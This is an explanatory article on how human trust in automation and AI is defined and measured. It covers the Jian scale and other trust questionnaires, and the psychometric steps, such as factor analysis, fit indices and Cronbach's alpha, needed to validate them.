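# Measuring human trust in artificial agents: the validity of trust scales and the case for calibrated trust

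## What does it mean to trust a machine?

Researchers in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that deals with how people work with machines, study trust in automation. They want to know how much people trust autopilots, alarms, robots and AI systems, all of which make mistakes, and whether that trust matches how well the machines work. They mostly use questionnaires to find out. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field its most common definition of trust, defines automation broadly as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

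Suppose an autopilot is flying a plane toward an airport in bad weather, and the pilot must decide whether to let it land the plane or take the controls. The autopilot has worked on every earlier flight, but the pilot did not write its software and cannot be sure how it will handle a sudden gust. A bad choice could kill people, and taking over is also risky because the pilot could make a mistake.

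Researchers call it misuse when people rely on a machine they should not rely on, and disuse when they fail to rely on one they should. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as the aircraft headed for a crash. They also cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

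### Why trust needs uncertainty and something to lose

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The agent may be a machine or another human, as long as it acts on the world on the person's behalf. AI researchers use this definition more than any other, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025).

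The concept comes from research on people in organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the trusting person, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other. They include vulnerability to another party because it distinguishes trust from cooperation, predictability and other kinds of risk-taking. If a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, an employee may cooperate with a colleague they do not trust, because they have little to lose. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody would trust that boss with bad news. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but on this account that is a gamble rather than trust, because no other party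 is involved.

Uncertainty matters for a similar reason. A pilot who knew exactly what the autopilot would do in every gust would not need to trust it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) write in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that without uncertainty or risk, certainty and control replace trust. Experimenters therefore have to give participants something to lose. Some have paid bonuses for running a simulated pasteurisation plant well, and others have had participants plan a convoy's route under threat of a simulated attack. The bonus puts participants' own money at stake, but the simulated attack harms nobody, so participants have to imagine the risk. A study that relies on this may measure something closer to their opinion of the machine than their trust in it.

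*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) defines trust more broadly, as confidence that an entity can complete a task, even if failure would not leave the trusting person directly vulnerable. This is closer to everyday speech, in which people say they trust a calculator. But it drops the distinction Mayer and colleagues made between trust and confidence, and most definitions in the AI literature still require risk.

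A second difficulty in applying the idea to machines is that Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party whom the trusting person sees as acting with volition, and an autopilot has none. Lee and See answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people readily attribute motives to machines that talk or otherwise resemble people. Whether a machine can be trusted in the moral sense remains in dispute. Lee and See also note that two people who work together each know that the other is forming a view of them, which is not true of a person and a machine. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants who thought they were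 dealing with a person were more likely to delegate if they believed that others saw them as untrustworthy. That belief made no difference to delegation to the machine, which was more closely related to participants' trust in it.

This may partly explain why the two literatures use different words. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that writers usually describe trust between people as a "willingness" and trust in automation as an "attitude". They trace the use of "attitude" to theories of technology acceptance, in which attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape use.

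### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Four things are easy to confuse when a pilot uses an autopilot. The autopilot's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone knows about them. Perceived trustworthiness is the pilot's judgement of those qualities. Trust is the pilot's attitude towards the autopilot, based partly on that judgement. Reliance is the pilot's behaviour, in this case leaving the autopilot engaged.

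People can quickly misjudge what a machine is able to do. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a user who concludes that a chatbot is highly competent because it repeatedly writes excellent poetry. The user may be right about its poetry but has learned nothing about its grasp of tax law. For the same reason, Mayer and colleagues insisted that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?"

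Lee and See distinguish attitude from behaviour using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in their own skill. Someone with no alternative may rely on a machine they distrust.

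Mayer and colleagues suggest a simple rule for the last step, from trust to action. A person compares their trust in the other party with the risk they see in the situation, judged separately from their view of that party, and takes the risk only if trust is greater. A pilot whose trust in the autopilot never changes might then leave it on at cruising altitude and switch it off near the ground in a storm. The rule is only a sketch, since it gives no common unit for trust and risk, but it shows why behaviour can change while trust stays the same. A good or bad outcome then alters how trustworthy the other party seems the next time.

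Scharowski and colleagues point out that if trust is an attitude, a study that records only whether people followed a machine's advice has not measured it. Some questionnaires also fail to measure trust, because they cover a system's capability or good intentions and so measure perceived trustworthiness. Kohn and colleagues distinguish trust from five other components in the model of Mayer and colleagues: perceived trustworthiness, the person's propensity to trust, perceived risk, risk-taking behaviour and its outcomes. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, observes that some papers treat trustworthiness as an objective property of the machine and others as the user's subjective judgement.

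### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of evidence that people use to decide whether a machine deserves trust. They match these to the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues thought people look for in one another: ability (skill in the relevant area), integrity (holding to principles the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit).

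| Basis of trust | What it concerns | What a pilot might know | Counterpart between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does, now and in the past | The autopilot has held its course on every flight this year | Ability |
| Process | How the machine works, and whether its method suits the situation | It follows a radio beam that nearby hills can distort | Integrity |
| Purpose | Why its designers made it, and whether this use falls within their intent | Its makers designed it for cruising and not for landing in a crosswind | Benevolence |

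Ability applies easily to machines, but integrity and benevolence fit them much less well, as Kohn and colleagues concede.

The three kinds of evidence support one another. A pilot who knows about the radio beam can foresee a failure that a spotless record would not reveal. Trust based on only one of them tends to be fragile, and Lee and See think this helps explain why trust in automation sometimes survives a failure and sometimes collapses.

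Researchers have disagreed about the order in which the bases of trust develop. Studies of couples suggested that trust begins with predictability, then dependability, and ends in faith, and the psychologist Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to grow the same way. But Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found the reverse pattern, with faith important early on. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of what it did. On this view, the bases are kinds of information, and people use whichever kind they have. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, later repeated the procedure with undergraduates at a simulated pasteuriser, and faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. One replication with students cannot settle the order, but it is evidence against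 a fixed order.

### Disposition, situation and experience

Two pilots with the same autopilot and the same information may trust it differently, and one pilot's trust may change from day to day. Researchers usually sort these differences into the three layers of trust that Hoff and Bashir identified in a review of 101 papers on trust in automation.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, before they meet any particular machine. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. A driver's trust in an automated car may vary with the weather, the light, the state of the road, whether the car is overtaking, and how confident the driver feels about taking the wheel. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system, and *Adaptive trust calibration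 for human-AI collaboration* describes two kinds, initial and dynamic. Initial learned trust is what a person brings to the first encounter, for instance from the system's reputation, while dynamic learned trust forms and changes during use.

A person's disposition to trust should matter most at the start, when they have little else to go on, and matter less as they gain experience with the machine. A trusting disposition is also different from gullibility. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. The experimenters had not expected this result. Lee and See tentatively suggest that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

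A trust score taken before first use reflects a different mixture of the three layers than one taken after an hour's work with the machine. Definitions of the layers also vary between papers. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes situational trust as trusting *behaviour* that varies with mood, fatigue and surroundings, which conflates the attitude with the reliance that Lee and See carefully separated from it. *More Than a Feeling*, on trust in robots, uses a version with no situational layer, only propensity, initial learned trust and dynamic learned trust.

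### From pasteurisation plants to AI

The engineer Thomas Sheridan was among the first to suggest, in the 1970s and 1980s, that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other. In an early paper on military command and control, he proposed seven attributes to consider, including statistical reliability, robustness, understandability and the user's familiarity with the system. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, when Muir proposed a model of how people might adjust their trust in decision aids.

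In the early experiments, people ran simulated industrial plants and could control each part by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't harm the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to other components. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis that Moray supervised, reports four experiments at a simulated pasteurisation plant. A fault affected trust over several trials. A statistical model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers, but it combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's individual bias, so these figures don't show how much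 trust alone explained.

The question of trust spread from industry, aviation and the military to offices, online shops and robots. Hancock and colleagues pooled the existing experiments on robots and found that trust was most closely associated with features of the robot itself, above all its performance, and less closely with features of the person or the surroundings. Research then turned to AI systems, which Li and colleagues treat as a new generation of automation. The large difference they identify is that older automation repeats tasks under fixed rules or commands, while AI has to handle uncertainty and make decisions in new situations. An operator of an older controller could at least hope to learn its rules. Sheridan argues that it is essentially impossible to understand how a large neural network reached a decision, so users have much less information about process and must rely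 more on performance and purpose.

Researchers have nonetheless applied the older concepts to AI with little change. *Trust in AI Revisited* (2026) criticizes these borrowed frameworks as still largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

Since Muir, this work has returned repeatedly to the idea of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how trustworthy the machine is. To tell whether a pilot trusts an autopilot too much or too little, we need a measure of trust that we can compare with the autopilot's actual performance.

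## What do trust questionnaires ask, and how was the most used one made?

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements or questions, called items. People answer each item on a numbered scale, and the researcher combines their answers into a score. According to Kohn and colleagues, the most used published questionnaire is the 12-item Checklist for Trust between People and Automation. Researchers also call it the Jian scale, after its first author, or TPA, TIAS or the Trust in Automation Scale.

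In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a technical report for the US Air Force, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) describe how they made the most used trust questionnaire. A journal article followed in 2000. They thought that earlier researchers had picked items to suit their own theories of trust. Those researchers had also assumed, without testing, that distrust is the opposite of trust and that people trust machines in the same way as they trust each other. Jian and colleagues started instead from the words that people connect with trust, using a method taken from a study of comfort and discomfort in sitting.

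### From 138 words to 30

Jian and colleagues collected 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English marked each word as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The students also wrote their own descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied 38 more words. The researchers then dropped words that most students found unrelated to trust, and words such as "assertion" that some students linked to trust and others to its absence. They report dropping 60 words and keeping 96, but dropping 60 of the 176 words would leave 116.

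They made an exception for words from earlier questionnaires, keeping them even if students had marked them as unrelated to trust. They kept "familiarity" for this reason, and it later became one of the 12 items.

Next, 120 students rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Some thought about trust between people, some about trust in automated systems and some about trust in general. Ratings for trust and distrust were strongly negatively correlated (about -0.95), so Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposites. The words most closely related to trust in automated systems were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and, despite the earlier doubts, "familiarity". For trust between people, "honesty" and "integrity" replaced "honor" and "familiarity". Jian and colleagues combined the ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated words for each kind of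 trust, which gave them 15 words for trust and 15 for distrust.

### Comparing the words in pairs

Thirty words make 435 pairs. Another 30 people, ten for each kind of trust, rated how similar the words in every pair were, from 1 ("totally different") to 7 ("almost the same"), which took them between one and two hours. For example, participants in the automation group had to compare "love" and "sneaky" as terms related to trust between people and automated systems.

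To check whether ten people were enough, Jian and colleagues measured how much the average ratings moved as they added each person:

$$S(n)=\sum_{i>j}\left[A_{ij}(n)-A_{ij}(n-1)\right]^2$$

Here $A_{ij}(n)$ is the average similarity of words $i$ and $j$ across the first $n$ people. In the automation group, $S(n)$ fell from 450.0 with the second person to 3.2 with the tenth, and they concluded that the ratings were stable. But $S(n)$ tends to fall however much people disagree, because each new person has less effect on the average. The tenth person moves it by only a tenth of the gap between their rating and the average of the other nine. A small $S(10)$ therefore doesn't show that another ten people would have given similar ratings.

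### From clusters to sentences

Jian and colleagues first tried factor analysis on the 120 students' ratings. This method explains answers that rise and fall together by a smaller number of unobserved quantities called factors. They found eight factors for trust in machines, which explained 79% of the variation but were hard to interpret, partly because two words can be equally related to trust without being similar to each other. One factor had "distrust" at one end and "promise", "loyalty", "love", "honesty" and "friendship" at the other.

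They therefore ran a cluster analysis on the pair ratings. Each word starts in its own group. The computer joins the two most similar words, then keeps joining the two most similar groups until all the words are in one group. The similarity of two groups is the average similarity of all pairs of words with one word from each group. The sequence of joins forms a tree, and cutting the tree at a chosen level leaves a set of clusters. Here, the two largest branches held the trust words and the distrust words.

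Jian and colleagues had to judge at what level to make the cut. The factor analysis had produced between 11 and 13 groups of words for each kind of trust, so they aimed for a similar number and ended up with 12 clusters. They wrote one statement for each. "Deception", "lie", "falsity", "betray", "misleading", "phony" and "cheat" became "The system is deceptive", while "beware" alone became "I am wary of the system". "The system is reliable" represented "honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love". Agreement that a system is reliable probably tells us little about friendship or love, so the statement covers far less than its cluster.

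Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026), note that Jian and colleagues did not explain how they turned words into statements. They also note that the clusters behind the 12 items seem to match the tree for trust between people, not the one for trust in machines. The captions of the two trees may have been swapped. Jian and colleagues write that "suspicion" grouped with both "distrust" and "mistrust" in the machine condition, which fits the tree labelled as trust between people. The items rest on responses from ten people, who were thinking about machines if the captions are swapped and about other people if they are not.

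### Scoring the answers

People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five items are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system". According to Kohn and colleagues, researchers can either report trust and distrust separately or reverse the ratings of the negative items and combine all 12 into a single trust score.

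A pilot who answers 2 to every negative item about an autopilot and 5 to every positive one averages 2 for distrust and 5 for trust. To get a single score, the researcher subtracts each negative answer from 8, which turns the 2s into 6s, and averages all 12 answers, which gives about 5.4. A single score can hide large differences between people. Someone who answers 4 to everything scores 4, while someone who answers 7 to everything, and so strongly agrees that the system is both deceptive and dependable, scores 4.5.

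### What Jian and colleagues did not test

Participants in the three studies judged words and did not work with a machine. Jian and colleagues also did not give the finished sentences to people who had just used an automated system. They called the scale "proposed" and said that it still needed validation. To test it, they suggested making a system perform worse and checking whether people both relied on the system less and gave it lower trust scores.

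They had also developed the scale around people's feelings about automated systems in general, but under its instructions respondents give their impression of "the system while operating a machine". A researcher who gives it to pilots after a flight is using it in a way its developers had not yet tried.

The studies may also have measured the meanings of words more than trust itself. Jian and colleagues found that the words fell in a similar order for all three kinds of trust, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89, and concluded that people think about trust in machines much as they think about trust in people. But participants could have produced much the same order just by comparing what the words mean, since "cheat" and "betray" have similar meanings whatever a person is trusting.

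### Scales that start from theory

Other researchers began with a theory of what trust consists of and wrote items to fit it. Muir based her items on the stages of trust suggested by studies of couples. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* lists her items, which ask how far a person can predict the system's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope in future, and how much they trust it overall. Lee and Moray adapted these questions for their experiments. The answers about predictability and dependability followed the same pattern as the answers about trust, which may be why, as Kohn and colleagues report, many later researchers kept only the trust question.

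Lee and Moray also paired a question about trust in the automatic controller with one about the operator's confidence in running the plant by hand. If trust is higher than self-confidence, the operator should leave the job to the machine. This makes the pair useful in experiments where people can switch between manual and automatic control.

Madsen and Gregor wrote the Human-Computer Trust scale for computer systems that give advice. It has 25 items, five each on reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Researchers often average them all into one score, although the items measure quite different things. One of the faith items is "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct", which a sensible user of an unreliable system ought to disagree with. One of the attachment items is about whether the person would feel a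 sense of loss without the system, but people can miss a program they enjoyed using without having trusted its advice.

Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI asks people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will act consistently, make errors, tell the truth and so on. The full scale has 40 items, including one on whether the robot can tell friend from foe. A 14-item version is better suited to automation without a body. Schaefer designed the scale for use before and after people work with the robot, so that researchers can see how experience changes people's answers. Because the answers are percentages, researchers can compare some of them directly with the robot's record. If people think a robot makes errors 10% of the time and it makes them 30% of the time, their estimate is too favourable.

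However, estimating a robot's errors differs from having an attitude towards it. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used both Schaefer's scale and one for industrial robots, and describes Schaefer's as a considered judgement of the robot's performance. The industrial scale focuses more on how people feel while working beside the robot, and includes the item "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy".

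Körber's questionnaire starts from a definition of trust close to that of Mayer and colleagues. The 19 items listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry cover the system's competence, how well the person understands it, and whether they have used similar systems. Two items are about the developers, including whether they take the user's well-being seriously, so researchers can ask about good intentions without attributing any to the machine. Only a few items, such as "I trust the system", are directly about trust, and researchers who want to measure only that attitude can analyse them separately.

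Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, who work on US military systems, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that the defence community had previously judged trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. TOAST has nine items about how well people understand the system and how well it performs. Kohn and colleagues therefore class it as a measure of perceived trustworthiness rather than of trust itself.

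Other scales measure people's general propensity to trust machines, usually before they use the machine in the experiment. The Complacency Potential Rating Scale has 20 items about everyday automation such as cash machines. Merritt and Ilgen's six-item scale also measures this propensity, but researchers can give it again after the experiment to see how far trust in the particular machine has moved away from the person's general propensity.

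| Scale | Items | What it asks about | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | Confidence, dependability, integrity, deception, harm | After a block of trials or at the end |
| Muir's items | 4 | Predictability, dependability, faith, overall trust | Experiments with automatic controllers, often with only the last item |
| Lee and Moray's pair | 2 | Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself | Tasks where people can take over from the machine |
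| Human-Computer Trust scale | 25 | Reliability, competence, understandability, faith, attachment | Computer systems that give advice |
| Schaefer's scale | 40 or 14 | Percentage of the time a robot behaves in certain ways | Before and after working with a robot |
| Körber's scale | 19 | Competence, understanding, familiarity, developers, propensity, trust | Automated systems in general, sometimes only in part |
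| TOAST | 9 | Understanding and performance | Originally for military systems |
| Complacency Potential Rating Scale | 20 | Attitudes to everyday automation | Before people use the machine |

Longer questionnaires are hard to use during a task because people have to stop work to answer them. To follow trust from minute to minute, experimenters may ask a single question repeatedly, or ask only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The second method records changes in trust but not its initial level.

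### How many questionnaires there are

Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, searched for experiments that had asked people about their trust in robots, computers and other automation. They found 173 papers published up to June 2021, which used 62 different questionnaires. The Jian scale appeared in 21.7% of the papers, Muir's in 8.0%, and Madsen and Gregor's in 4.0%. Schaefer's and Körber's each appeared in one paper (0.6%).

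Körber's scale was only about three years old by then, but experimental papers had cited it about 25 times a year since its publication, compared with 22 times a year for the Jian scale. These are averages over each scale's lifetime, which puts the older Jian scale at a disadvantage if it took time to become known. Researchers may also cite a scale without using it.

Researchers used questions they had written themselves in 33.7% of the papers, and about one in eight papers relied on a single question. These groups overlap because some papers combined questions from several places. Kohn and colleagues also found that questions written by the researchers were the most common way of measuring trust in automation, and that most consisted of one item like "how much do you trust this system?" They suspect that some researchers don't know about the existing scales and that others have found them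 unsuitable. If researchers need a single question, they recommend taking it from an existing scale and citing the source, so that others can at least compare results.

More recent reviews do not suggest that researchers have settled on a standard. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in Human–Robot Interaction (HRI)* (2025) covers 34 papers from 2014 to 2024. It reports that 26.5% used custom questions, 20.6% used validated tools and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. But seven of the papers were themselves reviews, with no participants to question, and without them nine of 27 papers used custom questions, again a third.

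*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 journal articles on AI published before December 2023 and found many different definitions and questionnaires. It left out studies with only one trust question, so it cannot show how common those are. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026), a University of Padua thesis, found 63 studies of AI and robots from 2023 to 2026 and sorted 263 trust items into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. The HRI Scale Database lists seven trust questionnaires for research on robots alone, each with 10 to 40 items. Two are versions of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which also asks about a robot's moral qualities.

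Razin and Feigh think there is more agreement than these numbers suggest. They compared the better-tested questionnaires, which use many different names for what they measure, and grouped those measures into ten factors. In their view, the questionnaires capture parts of the same underlying trust. But two questionnaires can cover similar topics and give different scores for the same person, so researchers need to compare the scores as well as the topics.

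Some of the overlap comes from researchers borrowing items from earlier scales. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used an eight-item scale by Hoffman and colleagues in an experiment with AI models that base their predictions on concepts people can understand. The scale's item "I am wary of the system" is also in the Jian scale, "I like using the system for decision making" is also in Madsen and Gregor's, and an item comparing the system with a novice human user closely resembles one of Schaefer's. The experimenters reversed the wording of three items, including the one about liking the system.

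Researchers are now writing trust questionnaires for generative AI, which produces text and images. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) started with 63 items from earlier scales of trust in people and machines, including the Jian scale. The researchers then held 12 interviews and two focus groups to find what those items had missed. Most of the new items could be merged with existing ones, but nine could not. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) developed another scale, also drawing on established measures for its first items. It also lists a separate 2026 questionnaire on emotional trust in generative AI, which covers whether people feel the system recognises their emotions and whether they form a bond with it.

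## What must a questionnaire show before its scores can be believed?

Suppose a pilot fills in the Jian scale after a flight and scores 5.4 out of 7. Before researchers can interpret that score as trust in the autopilot, they need evidence of the scale's validity, which is the degree to which it measures what its developers say it measures. Psychologists call collecting this evidence validation. It has several steps, and a scale that passes one may still fail the next.

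### Covering the concept

Validation begins with a definition of trust, because without one nobody can tell which items are missing and which do not belong. Under Lee and See's definition, a trust scale should ask whether people expect the machine to help them when something could go wrong. For an autopilot, an item about whether the cockpit display looks attractive would not belong, and a scale that asked only about the makers' good intentions would leave out whether people think it can fly the plane. Psychologists call adequate coverage content validity and judge it mostly by argument. Developers collect items from theory and earlier scales, then ask experts what to add or drop.

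Schaefer asked 11 experts from US military and university laboratories how important each of 73 items was to a trust scale, and cut the list to 42. But according to reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), Schaefer's 2016 paper on the scale does not define trust. Without a shared definition, two experts may rate the same item as important for different reasons.

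Razin and Feigh point out that the Jian scale was built from only the words with the strongest ratings, which excluded more neutral ones such as "competence", "predictability" and "certainty". This leaves a gap, because Muir and Moray had found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. The items "The system is reliable" and "The system is dependable" partly fill it, but a pilot could interpret both items as being about the autopilot's skill or about its good faith.

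### Finding the factors

The next step needs answers from many people. Saad, Roesler and colleagues (2026), in *The human-robot interaction scale database*, ask for at least ten people per item. Developers then use factor analysis, which Jian and colleagues had tried on their word ratings, to find out how many factors could explain the pattern of answers. In the simplest case there is one factor, and each answer depends on it like this:

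$$x_i=\lambda_i F+e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's answer to item $i$, $F$ is the factor, which is meant to be trust, and $e_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the link between the item and the factor. If we standardize the answers and the factor, and the other influences are unrelated to one another, items $i$ and $j$ should correlate at $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. Items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

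In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher does not say in advance which items belong together. The computer finds factors that reproduce the correlations, and the researcher decides how many to keep. One guide is a factor's eigenvalue, which is roughly the amount of variation it accounts for, with each item contributing one unit. An old rule keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, since a factor that accounts for less variation than a single item is a poor summary of several. Parallel analysis is stricter and keeps only factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size.

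The researcher then drops items that load weakly or on several factors at once. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which developed a questionnaire about emotional bonds with AI, kept items that loaded at least 0.40 on their main factor and below 0.30 on the others. It also allowed the factors to correlate, which is usually sensible for trust too, because people who think a machine is competent will often think well of its makers.

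Madsen and Gregor wrote the items in their Human-Computer Trust scale to measure five parts of trust. Their analysis produced five factors, but not the five they had intended. According to Razin and Feigh, Madsen and Gregor had tested the scale on only 75 people, about three per item. The items on reliability and technical competence did worst, probably because many shared the same words and sentence structure. Items with similar wording tend to form a factor of their own. Negative items also tend to do this, which makes it harder to tell whether the Jian scale measures one thing or two.

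All of this assumes that trust causes the answers, which makes the questionnaire what psychologists call a reflective measure. Some questionnaires are better understood as formative measures, whose items together make up the concept. For example, an autopilot can be skilful but impossible to understand, so the items in a checklist of its good qualities need not agree or form a single factor. A developer has to decide which kind of measure a trust scale is before expecting its items to correlate.

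### Testing the factors on new people

An exploratory analysis always finds some pattern, but part of that pattern may be due to who happened to take part. Developers therefore follow it with a confirmatory factor analysis, in which they state in advance which items belong to which factor and test that model on different people. For the questionnaire on emotional bonds, the developers used one group of 237 people to find the factors and another 237 to test them. The HRI Scale Database's *Robot Threat Assessment (RoTA) Scale* (2025) entry withholds a point from that scale because its developers used the same people for both analyses.

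The computer finds the loadings that bring the model's predicted correlations as close as possible to the observed ones, then summarises the remaining mismatch as a number called chi-squared ($\chi^2$). If the model is exactly right, chi-squared should be about equal to the model's degrees of freedom ($df$), which is the number of observed variances and correlations minus the number of values the computer could adjust. In large samples, even trivial mismatches can push chi-squared well above $df$, so researchers also report indices of fit.

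| Index | What it measures | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Mismatch per degree of freedom, allowing for sample size | At most 0.06, or 0.08 by a looser standard |
| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Typical gap between observed and predicted correlations | At most 0.08 |
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a model in which all items are unrelated | At least 0.95, or 0.90 by a looser standard |

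SRMR is the easiest to picture. A value of 0.08 means that when the model predicts a correlation of 0.56, the real one is typically somewhere around 0.48 or 0.64. The other two start from the amount by which chi-squared exceeds the degrees of freedom:

$$\text{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2-df}{df\,(N-1)}}\qquad \text{CFI}=1-\frac{\chi^2-df}{\chi^2_0-df_0}$$

$N$ is the number of people, and the subscript 0 marks the model in which no items are related. If chi-squared is smaller than the degrees of freedom, researchers set the difference to zero.

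Merritt and colleagues tested a scale of people's tendency to become complacent about automation, with one part on reducing workload and another on monitoring the machine. Razin and Feigh report a chi-squared of 84.33 with 34 degrees of freedom, an RMSEA of 0.08 and a CFI of 0.92. These figures meet the looser standards for model fit but not the stricter ones. Merritt and colleagues concluded that the two parts should be separate scales.

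Good fit also doesn't show what the factor is. If everyone who liked the autopilot's voice gave it high ratings on all 12 items, a one-factor model could fit perfectly even though the factor was liking rather than trust. Researchers can use the same method to check whether a scale works the same way in different groups or languages, a property called measurement invariance.

### Agreement between items

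If several items measure the same thing, people's answers to them should agree. This is internal consistency, which psychologists usually call a scale's reliability. One way to check it is to split the items into two halves and see how well people's scores on one half match their scores on the other. Cronbach's alpha, which nearly everyone reports, is in effect the average result over all possible splits. Its standardised form depends on only two numbers:

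$$\alpha=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Here $k$ is the number of items and $r$ is their average correlation. Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They also want it below 0.95, or even 0.9, because a very high alpha suggests that the items repeat each other. For example, a scale made up of "I trust the system", "I can trust the system" and "The system is trustworthy" could have a very high alpha, but asking all three would reveal little more than asking one.

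Alpha rises with the number of items, even if the items correlate no more strongly with each other. If the average correlation between items is 0.3, a 4-item scale has an alpha of 0.63, a 12-item scale 0.84 and a 25-item scale 0.91. The Jian scale has 12 items and Madsen and Gregor's has 25, so comparing their alphas directly would favour the longer one. A single question has no alpha, because alpha is calculated from the correlations between items.

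Many papers treat a high alpha as proof that a scale measures one thing, but it isn't. Imagine a 12-item "trust" scale in which six items are about an autopilot's competence and six are about how comfortable the seats are. Items correlate at 0.6 within each group and at 0 across the groups. Twelve items make 66 pairs, of which 30 are within a group and 36 across, so the average correlation is

$$r=\frac{30\times0.6+36\times0}{66}\approx0.27$$

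and alpha is

$$\alpha=\frac{12\times0.27}{1+11\times0.27}\approx0.82$$

A twelve-item questionnaire can have a high enough Cronbach's alpha to pass as an established scale even if one half is unrelated to the other. An exploratory factor analysis would reveal the two separate factors, for example with two eigenvalues of 4 and ten of 0.4. Alpha therefore means little until the factors have been checked.

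Alpha also assumes that every item has the same loading, which is rarely true. McDonald's omega drops that assumption. For a scale with one factor and standardised items,

$$\omega=\frac{(\sum\lambda_i)^2}{(\sum\lambda_i)^2+\sum(1-\lambda_i^2)}$$

which is the share of the variation in total scores that comes from the factor. If a scale has several factors, researchers can calculate omega in two ways. Total omega counts variation from all the factors, while hierarchical omega counts only what comes from a general factor behind all the items. In the autopilot and seat example, total omega is 0.9 and hierarchical omega is 0. Razin and Feigh suggest a minimum of 0.8 for total omega and about 0.65 to 0.7 for hierarchical omega, and complain that trust researchers seldom use either.

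Low consistency matters because random error in the answers makes real relationships look weaker than they are. Suppose a trust scale has a consistency of 0.64 and trust perfectly determines how often pilots leave the autopilot on. Even if the pilots' behaviour were recorded without error, the scores would correlate with it at only $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$.

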